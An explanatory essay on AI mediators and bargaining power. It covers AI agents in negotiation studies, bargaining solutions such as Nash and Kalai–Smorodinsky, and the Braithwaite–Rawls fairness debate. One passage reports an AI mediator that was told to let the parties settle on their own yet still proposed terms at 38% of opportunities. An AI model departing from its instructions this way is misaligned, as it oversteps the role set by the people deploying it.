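# Should an AI mediator's proposals reflect the parties' bargaining power or ignore it?

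## What does an AI mediator propose, and what counts as bargaining power?

In mediation, a neutral third party helps people settle a dispute or reach a deal but has no authority to make them agree. An AI mediator is an AI system that does part of this work by drafting a possible agreement, which the parties are free to refuse. The parties seldom have equal bargaining power. One side may have plenty of other offers while the other has none, or one side may be able to do the other real damage if the talks fail. Whether the stronger side should get more because it is stronger is an old question in economics and moral philosophy. Any number an AI mediator puts into a draft implies some answer, whether or not the system's makers considered the question.

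### Proposing, deciding and drafting

Mediators and arbitrators have different legal powers. UNCITRAL (2018), the United Nations commission that drafts model statutes on international trade, defines mediation in its Model Law as a process in which parties ask a third person to help them try to reach an amicable settlement, and adds that this person cannot impose a solution. An arbitrator can issue an award that binds the loser even if the loser objects. The Model Law also bars a mediator from later arbitrating the same dispute unless the parties agree otherwise.

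AI systems now arbitrate as well as mediate. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction cases argued on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Its developers trained it on past construction awards. The parties check whether it has understood their submissions, and a human arbitrator then revises the outcome where necessary and issues the award. The procedure is voluntary, but a party that enters it cannot refuse the result. In mediation, the parties can refuse the settlement at the end and can usually also leave at any time, as UNCITRAL's *Notes on Mediation* (2021) explains. An arbitrator can therefore disregard what a party would get by walking out, but a mediator who does so may produce a draft that nobody signs.

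Much of a mediator's work is calming people down, asking what each side needs and clearing up misunderstandings, without suggesting terms. Some AI systems do only this kind of work. The one in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) prepares people for a mediation before they meet, and its designers tested it on a quarrel between roommates. Other mediators do suggest terms. A common way is the "mediator's proposal", a single take-it-or-leave-it figure that the mediator names near the end of the talks. The case settles only if both sides accept. According to Stark's *The Art of Making a Mediator Proposal*, a party that refuses never learns that the other accepted. Some human mediators already have AI prepare these proposals, according to a survey by Cole in *Artificial Intelligence and Mediation*.

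Mediators call their work facilitative when they only help the parties talk and evaluative when they suggest solutions. John Lande, in an essay for a Wolters Kluwer blog, *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, thinks this division is misleading and wants mediators to choose techniques as the moment requires. An AI mediator can easily cross from one role to the other, so a system installed to keep a conversation civil may also propose terms. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) told an AI mediator to let a buyer and a seller settle on their own if possible. It still suggested trade-offs at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, compared with 7% for novice human mediators given nearly the same instructions.

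### Why every draft takes a view

The dispute in that experiment was over a basketball jersey. One of the AI mediator's suggestions was that the buyer post a brief apology and the seller take down a hostile review and give a 20% store credit. The size of the credit determines how the two sides split the benefit of settling, but the mediator's instructions contained no rule for choosing it.

When nobody gives the model a rule, its proposals follow a tendency from its training, which is hard to identify. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested how four models from 2024 divided goods among people who valued them differently. One of its examples shows how much the result depends on the criterion. Three goods are worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person and 35, 40 and 25 to another. Giving each good to whoever values it most leaves them with 80 and 40. Making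 the worse-off person as well off as possible gives them 45 and 65. Exact equality gives them 35 each, but one good is wasted. The models chose the largest total unless the prompt asked for fairness, and even then they seldom equalised. But when they could choose from a list of options, two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently favoured equality.

Newer models are similarly sensitive to wording. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) cast models as recipients and asked them about their own share of a treasure. For three of the models, the standard of fairness depended on the question. When they could see everyone's share, they reasoned about proportional shares or envy if asked whether their own share was acceptable, but about their own payoff if asked whether they would rather swap.

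The treatment of bargaining power is also accidental. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had AI agents haggle over a house and varied which side was desperate. A weak buyer had small children, a cramped apartment and no other house in view. In the runs without a description of the house, some models, including GPT-4o-mini, repeatedly settled on $225,000 whichever side was desperate. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Liang and Xu had nine models bargain over supply contracts. When the same model played both buyer and seller under a common prompt, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The agents in both studies bargained for one side, and a model instructed to mediate may well behave differently. Still, a firm that installs an AI mediator without specifying how to divide the gains has probably chosen a division by choosing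 the vendor.

An AI mediator that proposes the settlement it predicts the parties would reach anyway still reflects their bargaining power. Cole's survey found mediators who give an AI the offers so far, along with their own experience of similar cases, and have it simulate the rest of the negotiation; the results came within 5% of the actual outcome. If such a forecast is accurate, proposing it favours the stronger party about as much as haggling would have.

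### Fallback, surplus and the participation condition

To say how far a proposal favours anyone, one needs to know what each party would have without it. Economists therefore start from two things: what the parties can achieve together, and what each is left with if they fail. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives the standard set-up, in which a buyer and a seller, or a worker and an employer, can create a surplus only by agreeing on one alternative, and otherwise resort to their outside options. (Theorists often call the neutral person who picks the alternative an arbitrator, even where the parties could walk away.)

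A party's *fallback*, or disagreement payoff, is what it gets if there is no agreement. The related term in negotiation manuals is BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The parties' fallbacks together make up the *disagreement point*, which theorists call the threat point when threats shape it. The *surplus* is what an agreement yields beyond the sum of the fallbacks.

Suppose a retailer and a small supplier can earn a combined $100,000 a year if the retailer stocks the supplier's goods. In case 1, without a deal, the retailer could stock another brand and earn $40,000, and the supplier could sell at markets and earn $10,000. In case 2, the retailer has found a better alternative brand that would earn it $60,000, while the supplier could still earn $10,000 at markets. Both sides care only about the money, and the mediator knows all the figures.

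| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks (retailer / supplier) | 40 / 10 | 60 / 10 |
| Surplus | 50 | 30 |
| Surplus split equally | 65 / 35 | 75 / 25 |
| Whole 100 split equally | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Retailer's gain over its fallback at 50/50 | +10 | −10 |

Splitting the surplus equally means that each party first gets its fallback and then half of what remains. In case 1 that is 40 + 25 for the retailer and 10 + 25 for the supplier. Writing *r* and *s* for the two fallbacks, the retailer's share comes to

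*r* + (100 − *r* − *s*)/2 = 50 + (*r* − *s*)/2,

so each extra unit of fallback brings the retailer half a unit more in the deal. A rule that responds in this way is *power-sensitive*: its proposal changes when the parties' fallbacks or leverage change. Dividing the whole 100 equally is *power-blind*, since the answer is 50/50 whatever the fallbacks are.

The *participation condition* requires that a proposal leave no party worse off than its fallback would. In case 1, it allows any division that gives the retailer between 40 and 90. An equal split is within that range, so a retailer that cares only about money would accept it. In case 2, the range shrinks to 60 to 90, and the retailer would refuse an equal split because it does better with the other brand.

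AI agents do not always refuse a bad deal, though. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest tier of models signed contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest. An AI mediator working with weak agents would have to check for itself that neither party would lose money.

The mediator would also need to know the parties' true fallbacks, which they have reasons to hide. In *Game Over*, an essay on AI in negotiation, Eidenmüller (2024) points out that negotiators usually do not know each other's alternatives and gain by inventing good ones. If the retailer in case 1 pretended to have the better brand, a mediator that accepted this claim and split the surplus would propose 75/25 instead of 65/35.

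### Where bargaining power comes from

The retailer in the example has one source of power, a decent alternative, but real retailers have several. Eidenmüller describes how Walmart began using a chatbot in 2022 to renegotiate contracts with some of its suppliers. The chatbot offered a scripted menu of options. A supplier could, for instance, grant Walmart better payment terms in return for 30, 60 or 90 days' notice of termination. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers that took part. Eidenmüller thinks Walmart could confine its suppliers to such a menu because it dominates its market.

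Patience is another source of bargaining power, because the party less harmed by delay can hold out for more. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the patience written into each agent's prompt accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the gains were divided. That patience need not match how much delay would harm the firm behind the agent, so a firm that needs a quick deal can use an agent that bargains patiently.

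Bargaining power can also come from votes. If a committee decides by majority, a faction with 60 of the 100 votes can pass a text alone, so the other 40 members' fallback is whatever that faction would adopt without them.

Information and skill also matter, but knowing the other side's preferences seems to help an AI agent little if it does not use that knowledge. Eidenmüller cites work in game theory in which a better-informed party can capture nearly the whole surplus. In the experiments of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), however, AI sellers that knew the buyer's preferences tended to make concessions without getting anything of equal value in return, and the buyer got most of the gain.

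Bargaining power can also come from the quality of a party's AI assistant. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded real belongings for the company's employees without human intervention. Anthropic ran the market four times, twice with its strongest model for everyone and twice with a weaker model for some. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger agents got better prices, and the people with weaker ones did not realise they were losing out. This advantage does not always hold between vendors. Liang and Xu found that the more capable model took more when both models came from the same family, but Alibaba's flagship did worst of all as a seller against other vendors' models.

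Good alternatives, the ability to harm and votes all affect the disagreement point. Patience, information, skill and a better assistant mainly affect the haggling. A mediator that computes its draft from true fallbacks alone leaves these out, unless its formula gives the parties unequal weights, as some formal solutions allow. It is uncertain how much of this an AI mediator can detect. Cole lists predicting fallbacks among the uses mediators imagine for AI, but also warns that AI does not detect power dynamics or historical tensions.

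Eidenmüller draws an important distinction between two kinds of power that change the disagreement point. *Walk-away power* comes from having or being able to create a good fallback of one's own, while *power to harm* comes from being able to worsen the other party's fallback.

If the retailer in case 1 could persuade the market organisers to shut the supplier out should the talks fail, at no cost to itself, the supplier's fallback would drop from 10 to 0. The surplus would rise to 60, and splitting it equally would give 70/30. The retailer would also get 70/30 by finding a brand that earned it 50 instead of 40, because the split depends only on the difference between the two fallbacks. The threat increases the surplus even though the deal still produces 100, because it only makes the supplier worse off without a deal. Sometimes a retailer gains both kinds of power at once, as when it buys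 up the competing shops in town, which improves its own position and closes off the supplier's other outlets.

### Three possible answers

An AI mediator can reflect bargaining power, for example by splitting the surplus and proposing 65/35 in case 1 and 75/25 in case 2. It can ignore power and propose 50/50 in both, but then the retailer in case 2 goes elsewhere. Or it can count only some kinds of power. It might count the retailer's other brands but not the retailer's threat to have the supplier shut out of the markets. Its proposal in case 1 would then stay at 65/35 whether or not the retailer made the threat.

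## How do different rules turn bargaining power into a proposal?

Splitting the surplus equally is the simplest way to reflect bargaining power, but economists have devised several other formulas that an AI mediator could follow. If both parties care only about money, the best-known formulas all give the same answer, which depends on the fallbacks the mediator puts into them. They give different answers when an extra dollar means more to one party than to the other.

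### Nash's formula

The modern theory of bargaining starts with John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. He assumed that both were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and asked how much satisfaction each should expect from the chance to bargain.

Nash measured satisfaction by *utility*, a number inferred from a person's choices between gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between $25 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Then $25 has a utility to them halfway between that of nothing and that of $100. Choices like this determine everything about the scale except its zero and its unit, which are set by convention, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

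Nash then looked at all the pairs of utilities that the two people could reach by agreement, including agreements to draw lots, and imposed four conditions on the one they should choose:

- No other available agreement is better for both of them (efficiency).
- If the possible gains look the same from both sides, the two people gain equally (symmetry). Nash took this to express their equal bargaining skill.
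- Changing the zero or the unit of either person's utility makes no difference to the agreement (scale invariance).
- If they would choose some agreement from a large set, they would still choose it after some of the other options had dropped out (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

He proved that only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement with the largest product

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

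where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two utilities under the agreement and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the utilities of the fallbacks. This agreement is the *Nash solution*.

The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains. We can set both fallbacks to zero and choose the units so that this agreement gives each person a gain of 1. No other agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, since a lottery between such an agreement and the first one could have a product above 1. So all the possible gains lie inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where gains add up to 2. In that larger set, (1, 1) is the only point that satisfies both efficiency and symmetry. Independence then requires the same choice from the original set, because (1, 1) is available there too.

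In case 1, the retailer and the supplier have fallbacks of 40 and 10, and the total to divide is 100. Splitting the total equally gives them gains of 10 and 40 over these fallbacks, and the product of the gains is 400. Giving the retailer 80 and the supplier 20 also gives a product of 400. The product is largest, at 625, when the retailer gets 65 and the supplier gets 35. Nash's rule picks this split because it maximizes the product, and each party gains 25, half of the surplus.

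In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The units of each person's utility are arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill benefits more. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by 2.4 would raise his gain to 12, and the same swap would still have the largest product.

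### Unequal weights and patience

Without the symmetry condition, the formula can give the parties unequal weights. The weighted Nash solution maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^α × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^β,

and when utility is simply money, the parties share the surplus in the ratio α to β. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the retailer in case 1 would get 40 + 0.6 × 50 = 70.

One well-known source for these weights is patience. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which two people take turns making offers until one of them accepts, and each round of delay makes any deal worth less. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, survey this model and its descendants. Say that a deal one round later is worth a fraction δ₁ of its present value to player 1, and δ₂ to player 2. A sensible proposer offers the other side exactly what it would get by refusing and making the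 next offer itself. If player 1 keeps a share *x* when proposing and player 2 keeps *y* when proposing, then

1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*, so *x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

When each party values a deal one round later at 0.9 of its value now, whoever makes the first offer gets 52.6% of the gains. As the time between offers approaches zero, this advantage disappears and the split depends only on the rates at which the two parties discount the future. A party with a discount rate of 5% a year then gets two thirds when facing one with a rate of 10%. This split is a weighted Nash solution in which each party's weight is one divided by its discount rate.

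People may agree because they fear the talks will collapse, as well as because they are impatient. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analysed both motives in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* and found that each leads to the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible. If the risk of collapse is the main concern, the two sides have equal weights because they face the same risk.

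The weights depend heavily, though, on how delay affects the parties and on how many parties there are. If delay costs each side a fixed sum per round, rather than a fraction of the deal, the side with the slightly lower cost takes the whole surplus when it makes the first offer. When three parties take turns making offers and must all agree, any division can be an equilibrium, provided that each values a deal in the next round at least half as much as a deal now. A mediator who wanted to set the weights by patience would therefore need to know a lot about how delay affects each party.

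The theory behind these results predicts what self-interested bargainers will do, which is useful to an AI mediator whose job is to forecast the settlement and save everyone time. But the survey by Binmore and colleagues lists how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute among the questions to which the theory has only "peripheral relevance". If the mediator's job is to propose something fair, the fact that patient people usually do better is not by itself a reason to give them more.

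### Fractions, gains and sacrifices

An awkward consequence of Nash's independence condition is that a party can end up worse off because one of the options became better for that party. Suppose two partners with fallbacks of zero are choosing between three plans, or a lottery over them. The first plan is worth 100 to A and 0 to B, the second is worth 75 to each, and the third is worth 0 to A and 100 to B. Nash's rule picks the second. Now suppose the first plan improves and is worth 70 to B. The product of the partners' gains is 7,000 for this plan, compared with 5,625 for the second, so Nash's rule switches to it and B's gain drops from 75 to 70.

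*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces independence with a monotonicity condition, which protects a party from losing in this way when its own opportunities improve. The new set of axioms also leads to a single solution. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other got only its fallback. With the improved plan, each partner could gain at most 100, so they receive equal amounts, about 76.9 each on average, by drawing lots between the improved plan and the one that B likes best.

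The *equal-gains solution* is the efficient agreement that gives both parties the same gain in utility over their fallbacks, regardless of their maximum gains. The literature usually calls it egalitarian. It comes from *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977), where Kalai described it as one of a family of solutions in which the parties' gains are always in a fixed ratio, such as one to one or two to one.

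The *equal-sacrifice solution* starts from each party's best acceptable outcome, the one that leaves the other side with just its fallback, and requires both parties to fall short of that outcome by the same amount. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) treats equal gain and equal sacrifice as two reasonable notions of fairness that typically recommend different things, so a mediator told to be fair still has to choose between them. With three or more parties, an agreement that meets the equal-sacrifice condition may not exist.

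### Equal division and the maximin rule

The four solutions so far all start from the fallbacks, which equal division ignores.

The *maximin rule*, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, makes the worst-off party's total position as good as possible. In the retailer's case, if the mediator counts only income from the deal, the worst-off party is whoever gets the smaller share, so the rule leads to a 50/50 split. But if the mediator also counts savings, and the retailer has a million dollars in the bank while the supplier has no savings, the supplier remains worse off even with the entire $100,000, so the rule gives the supplier all of it.

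The retailer would refuse. With the participation condition, the mediator instead picks the proposal that is best for the worst-off party among those both could accept. In case 1, the retailer then gets its fallback of 40 and the supplier gets the other 60. Equal division with the same condition stays at 50/50 in case 1, but in case 2, where the retailer could earn 60 with the other brand, it gives the retailer 60 and the supplier 40.

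The participation condition therefore makes a power-blind rule respond to power, but only when a party's fallback is better than what the rule would otherwise give it. That party then gets an amount equal to its fallback and nothing more. By contrast, splitting the surplus gives the retailer 75 in case 2, which is 15 more than it could get elsewhere.

### When only money matters

Nash's rule, Kalai–Smorodinsky, equal gains and equal sacrifice rest on quite different ideas, but they agree completely if utility is just money and the parties can divide the money as they like. In case 1, the most the retailer can get is 90 and the most the supplier can get is 60. At 65/35:

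- both gain 25 over their fallbacks (equal gains);
- the product of the gains is at its maximum, 625 (Nash);
- both get half of their largest possible gain, which is 50 (Kalai–Smorodinsky);
- both fall 25 short of their best acceptable outcome (equal sacrifice).

Each party's largest possible gain is the whole surplus, which it gets when the other side receives only its fallback. Because this maximum is the same for both, giving each party an equal fraction of it produces equal gains, and so does having each fall short of it by the same amount. Nash noted that his own solution also gives both bargainers the same money profit in this situation.

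Many commercial disputes come close to this, and in them a long argument about whether the AI mediator should use Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky would waste time. The choice of baseline matters much more, and the right baseline is not always the fallback as a negotiator would describe it.

The survey by Binmore and colleagues distinguishes three ways in which people can fail to agree. The talks may drag on without result, an outside event may end them, or one side may walk out and take its best alternative. In a wage dispute, the deadlock payoffs are what the workers and employer live on during a strike, and the walk-out payoffs are what the workers could earn in other jobs and the employer could earn with other staff. In the alternating-offers model, Nash's formula should start from the deadlock payoffs, although according to the survey economists commonly use the walk-out payoffs. The option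 to walk out has no influence in this model unless it is better than the deal that bargaining would otherwise produce, because a worker who would earn more by staying cannot credibly threaten to leave.

In the retailer example, if neither side earns anything during the talks, both are equally patient, and each can take up its alternative only by ending the talks, then the baseline is 0/0. In case 1 the parties would settle on 50/50, because the retailer's other brand is worth only 40 and the retailer would lose by leaving. In case 2 the other brand is worth 60, so the supplier has to match it, and they would settle on 60/40.

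| Baseline for the split | Case 1 (retailer / supplier) | Case 2 (retailer / supplier) |
|---|---|---|
| What each gets by walking out | 65 / 35 | 75 / 25 |
| What each gets during deadlock, with walking out as a lower limit | 50 / 50 | 60 / 40 |

The second row is identical to equal division with the participation condition. Under these assumptions, the equal split is the realistic forecast, and splitting the surplus overpays the retailer. This will surprise anyone who sees an equal split as the kind choice and splitting the surplus as the realistic one.

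In intermediate cases, an outside event may end the talks at any moment, and the payoffs after such a breakdown count more the likelier it is. Suppose the chance of breakdown per year equals the rate at which both parties discount the future, and breakdown would leave the retailer with 40 and the supplier with 10. The baseline is then half of each, 20 and 5, and the parties would settle on 57.5/42.5.

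*On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* also objects that legal scholars often assume an equal split of the joint benefit from agreement, although most legal bargaining involves alternatives that are available only if someone ends the talks. But Binmore and colleagues warn that the result depends on small details of the procedure. If a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as in quick deals over the telephone, a threat to leave may or may not be credible, and several outcomes are possible. They also find it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about walk-out options in a related model.

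An AI mediator needs to know what happens to each side while the talks continue, as well as what each side will do if the talks fail.

### When a dollar is worth more to one side

The formulas disagree only when a party's satisfaction does not rise in proportion to its money. Suppose A and B are dividing $100. A's utility equals A's money in dollars. B's utility is 10 times the square root of B's money, so each additional dollar matters less to B than the one before. The full $100 is worth 100 to either of them, but $25 is already worth 50 to B. B would therefore accept $25 in place of a coin toss for $100 or nothing, while A would need $50. B might be someone with no savings and a bill to pay, and A might be a company for which this is one of hundreds of deals.

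A's fallback is worth 40 and B's is worth 0. A can get at most $100, a gain of 60. B can get at most $60, which leaves A with the value of its fallback and is worth 10√60, or about 77.5, to B. For each rule, the table shows the condition on B's money, *y*, the amount B receives, and, in the last column, the amount B would receive if A had no fallback either.

| Rule | Condition on *y* when A's fallback is 40 | B's money, A's fallback 40 | B's money, no fallbacks |
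|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 60 − *y* = 10√*y* | $17.8 | $38.2 |
| Nash | (60 − *y*) × 10√*y* is as large as possible | $20.0 | $33.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (60 − *y*)/60 = 10√*y*/77.5 | $22.9 | $38.2 |
| Equal sacrifice | *y* = 77.5 − 10√*y* | $26.2 | $38.2 |
| Maximin | 100 − *y* = 10√*y* | $38.2 | $38.2 |
| Equal division | *y* = 50 | $50.0 | $50.0 |

The equal-gains rule, which economists call the egalitarian solution, leaves B worst off when A has a fallback. It is also the most sensitive to bargaining power. A's fallback costs B $20.4 under equal gains, compared with $15.3 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, $13.3 under Nash and $12.0 under equal sacrifice.

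The egalitarian solution's name is easy to misread, because the rule equalises the parties' gains over their fallbacks rather than their final positions. In a working paper on related solutions, Saglam writes that Rawls recommended it. That makes sense if both fallbacks are zero, since equal gains then produce equal positions, as the last column of the table shows. When A starts from 40, however, A ends up with a utility of 82.2 and B with 42.2.

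The rules differ so much in their sensitivity because they use the parties' fallbacks in different ways. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares three of them for parties who can spend resources on weapons to improve their fallbacks. Under equal gains, a party's fallback counts directly in its favour. Under equal sacrifice, it counts only indirectly, by lowering the best outcome the other party can hope for. In the example, A's fallback lowers B's best acceptable outcome from 100 to 77.5 and leaves A's own at 100. Kalai–Smorodinsky uses both the fallbacks and the best outcomes, and its sensitivity falls in between. The paper leaves the Nash solution out of its main comparison because it was hard to handle algebraically, but in the paper's simulations Nash behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky. In our example, the sensitivity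 of Nash lies between those of Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal sacrifice.

The equal-sacrifice division can even be unaffected by bargaining power. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two countries that divide a resource and then trade the different goods they make from it. If the gains from trade are large enough, neither country wants to leave its rival with the bare minimum, because a poor rival has little to sell. When the two are equally armed, each country's best outcome then gives its rival more than the rival's fallback requires. Small changes in the fallbacks no longer affect either country's best outcome, so they don't affect the equal-sacrifice division.

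The last column of the table shows that when neither side has a fallback, Nash gives B only $33.3, while the other three bargaining solutions give B $38.2. B gets less because B's satisfaction levels off, not because A has a better alternative.

If A and B start with $50 each, moving one dollar from B to A raises A's utility by 2% but lowers B's by only about 1%, because a square root changes half as fast, in percentage terms, as the number under it. The product of their utilities therefore rises, and further transfers keep raising it until A has twice as much money as B, which is the split Nash's rule selects. B would get even less with a flatter utility curve. For example, if B's utility rose with the fourth root of money, B would get a fifth of the total.

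In Nash's theory, a curve like B's also describes someone who dislikes risk. It is well known that a party's greater risk aversion helps its opponent, but *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) found that this result depends on the usual theory of choice under risk. Under an alternative theory, risk aversion affects the bargain only when the outcome is itself a gamble.

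The result is plausible as a prediction, since people who are afraid of leaving with nothing often settle for little. But it is troubling for a mediator, because it gives less to the party who most needs to be sure of getting something. An AI mediator could use Nash's formula with equal weights and set both fallbacks to zero to take bargaining power out of the calculation, and B would still get less for being cautious.

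Maximin also gives B less than half, but for a different reason. With these numbers, B gets more utility than A from any given sum below $100, so B needs less money to reach the same utility. If the mediator measured outcomes in dollars instead of utility, maximin would give each party $50.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

That last step assumed that one unit of A's utility is the same amount of satisfaction as one unit of B's. Nothing in the choices between gambles shows this. B's utility could just as well be 20 times the square root of B's money. B would make exactly the same choices. Here is what doubling B's scale does to the division, with A's fallback at 40 as before:

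| Rule | B's money, original scale | B's money, doubled scale |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | $17.8 | $7.0 |
| Nash | $20.0 | $20.0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $22.9 | $22.9 |
| Equal sacrifice | $26.2 | $35.6 |
| Maximin | $38.2 | $17.2 |
| Equal division of money | $50.0 | $50.0 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules do not require a common scale for the parties' gains. The Nash rule ranks proposals by the product of the gains, so doubling the numbers for one party's gains doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule measures each party's gain as a fraction of the most that party could gain, so the unit cancels out. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* explains that economists usually think a rule that does not depend on each person's units and zero points cannot involve any comparison of utilities between people.

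Equal gains and equal sacrifice need comparable units, because "A gained as much as B" has no meaning otherwise. They don't need a common zero, because they compare only changes in utility. Maximin needs both, because the mediator must know where each person's scale starts to tell who is worse off overall. Equal division of money needs no utilities, but it works only if there is something like money to divide.

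If an AI mediator asks people how satisfied they would be with various drafts and equalises their stated gains, a party would therefore benefit from sounding hard to please. B's share drops from $17.8 to $7.0 if B doubles every satisfaction score it reports. Under equal sacrifice, a party would instead benefit from exaggerating its satisfaction.

A natural remedy is to score every party's outcome on the same scale, say from 0 for no deal to 100 for the best deal the other side could accept, and then choose the draft whose lowest score is highest. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, at least if the scores track utilities, though a designer could easily adopt it while intending Rawls's rule. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, proved a general version for any number of parties. Once each party's utility has been rescaled in this way, a modified Kalai–Smorodinsky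 solution makes the lowest as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. The rescaling brings bargaining power back in because it sets "no deal" to zero for everyone, even though no deal is worth more to a party with good alternatives. In the example, this mediator would give B $22.9, while Rawls's rule on the original scale would give B $38.2.

Rachmilevitch defends scale invariance as a matter of justice, not only of measurement. If utility stands for willingness to pay, invariance means that your share does not depend on how intensely the other person wants the thing, so neither of you can take advantage of the other for caring less. But intensity arguably should count sometimes. If a medicine will save B's life and merely ease A's headache, a scale-invariant rule leaves out the most important fact. The choice between the two families of rules depends partly on whether the mediator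 has good evidence of these differences, such as medical facts or people's incomes, or only the parties' word.

Recent theory suggests that no single formula is the correct one. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which division a society could uphold as a norm with the least enforcement. In his opening example, two people make something worth $1 together, and either could run off with the unfinished product and sell it for 60 cents. If the norm is an equal split, a penalty of 10 cents is enough to deter both. A 70/30 norm needs a penalty of 30 cents to deter the person due 30, so the equal split takes the least enforcement. But when the punishment is a fixed chance of being caught and losing everything, the norm that takes the least enforcement is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and other ways of enforcing the norm lead to Nash's. Which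 formula people regard as normal may therefore depend on how their community punishes those who take too much.

A mediator that cannot settle on a formula may still narrow the range. Rachmilevitch suggests that no party should get less than the least any reputable rule would give it, because a party that complained could then be told that a legitimate rule would have treated it worse. He uses three rules that compare the parties' utilities: equal gains, equal sacrifice and the utilitarian rule, which maximises their sum. On the original scale, the utilitarian rule gives B $25, and the three rules together allow B anything from $17.8 to $26.2. Rachmilevitch then requires that the proposal not depend on the parties' utility scales and not jump when the situation changes slightly. He proves that, for two parties, a rule that meets these requirements in every case must give each party at least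 the smaller of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky amounts. B would then get between $20 and $22.9.

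## Is it just to give people more because they can threaten more?

Each of these formulas determines how much a party gains from having a better fallback. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s, often over the same example, about whether it is just for a party to gain anything this way.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite (1955) devoted his inaugural lecture at Cambridge to two neighbours separated by a thin wall. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Braithwaite thought an arbitrator could use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, to decide how to divide the evenings between them. The table shows how much each man values the four possible outcomes of an evening. The numbers are those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), multiplied by 18 to remove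 the fractions.

| | Luke (piano) | Matthew (trumpet) |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 18 | 4 |
| Only Matthew plays | 9 | 18 |
| Neither plays | 3 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 2 |

Luke and Matthew each like playing alone best, and each would rather listen to the other than have both play at once. But Luke prefers silence to both playing, and Matthew has the opposite preference. If they cannot agree and both play, Luke gets his worst outcome but Matthew does not. Matthew therefore has less to fear from disagreement, which gives him a *threat advantage*. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

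Braithwaite derived these numbers from the geometry of a parabola, but they can also be reached by simple arithmetic. To put the two men's satisfaction in a common unit, he assumed that each would gain equally by switching from his most cautious strategy to the one that best holds the other down, as long as the other stayed cautious. With the numbers in the table, this makes six of Luke's units worth five of Matthew's. If each man tries to get as far ahead of the other as he can, playing is the better move for both, whatever the other does, so the disagreement point is the din of both playing. If Luke plays on 17 evenings out of 43, he averages 12.6 and Matthew averages 12.5. Compared with the din, Luke gains 12.6 and Matthew gains 10.5, which are equal gains at six to five.

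So Braithwaite's proposal is an equal-gains solution, and it gives Luke more evenings than some rival solutions do. From the same disagreement point, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lets Luke play on four evenings in 11, and the Nash solution on one in 14.

Matthew's advantage also depends on a threat he would rather not carry out. When Luke is playing the piano, Matthew gets 4 by listening and only 2 by joining in.

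### Rawls's reply

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, answered Braithwaite in a footnote by changing the instruments. In his version, Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Playing at the same time doesn't bother Matthew, so no agreement can give him anything better, and by Braithwaite's method it is fair for him to drum as often as he likes. "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls wrote. He did not object to game theory as an account of how rational and amoral egoists might behave.

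Rawls thought Braithwaite was wrong to start from a known case and accept the parties' preferences and positions as they are, because the man who minds noise less then wins for that reason alone. Rawls wanted people to settle the principles before they know whom they will favour. In the 1958 paper, the members of a society each propose principles for judging complaints, knowing that whatever they adopt will also bind them in future circumstances they cannot foresee, so a sensible person would choose as if an enemy were going to assign them their place.

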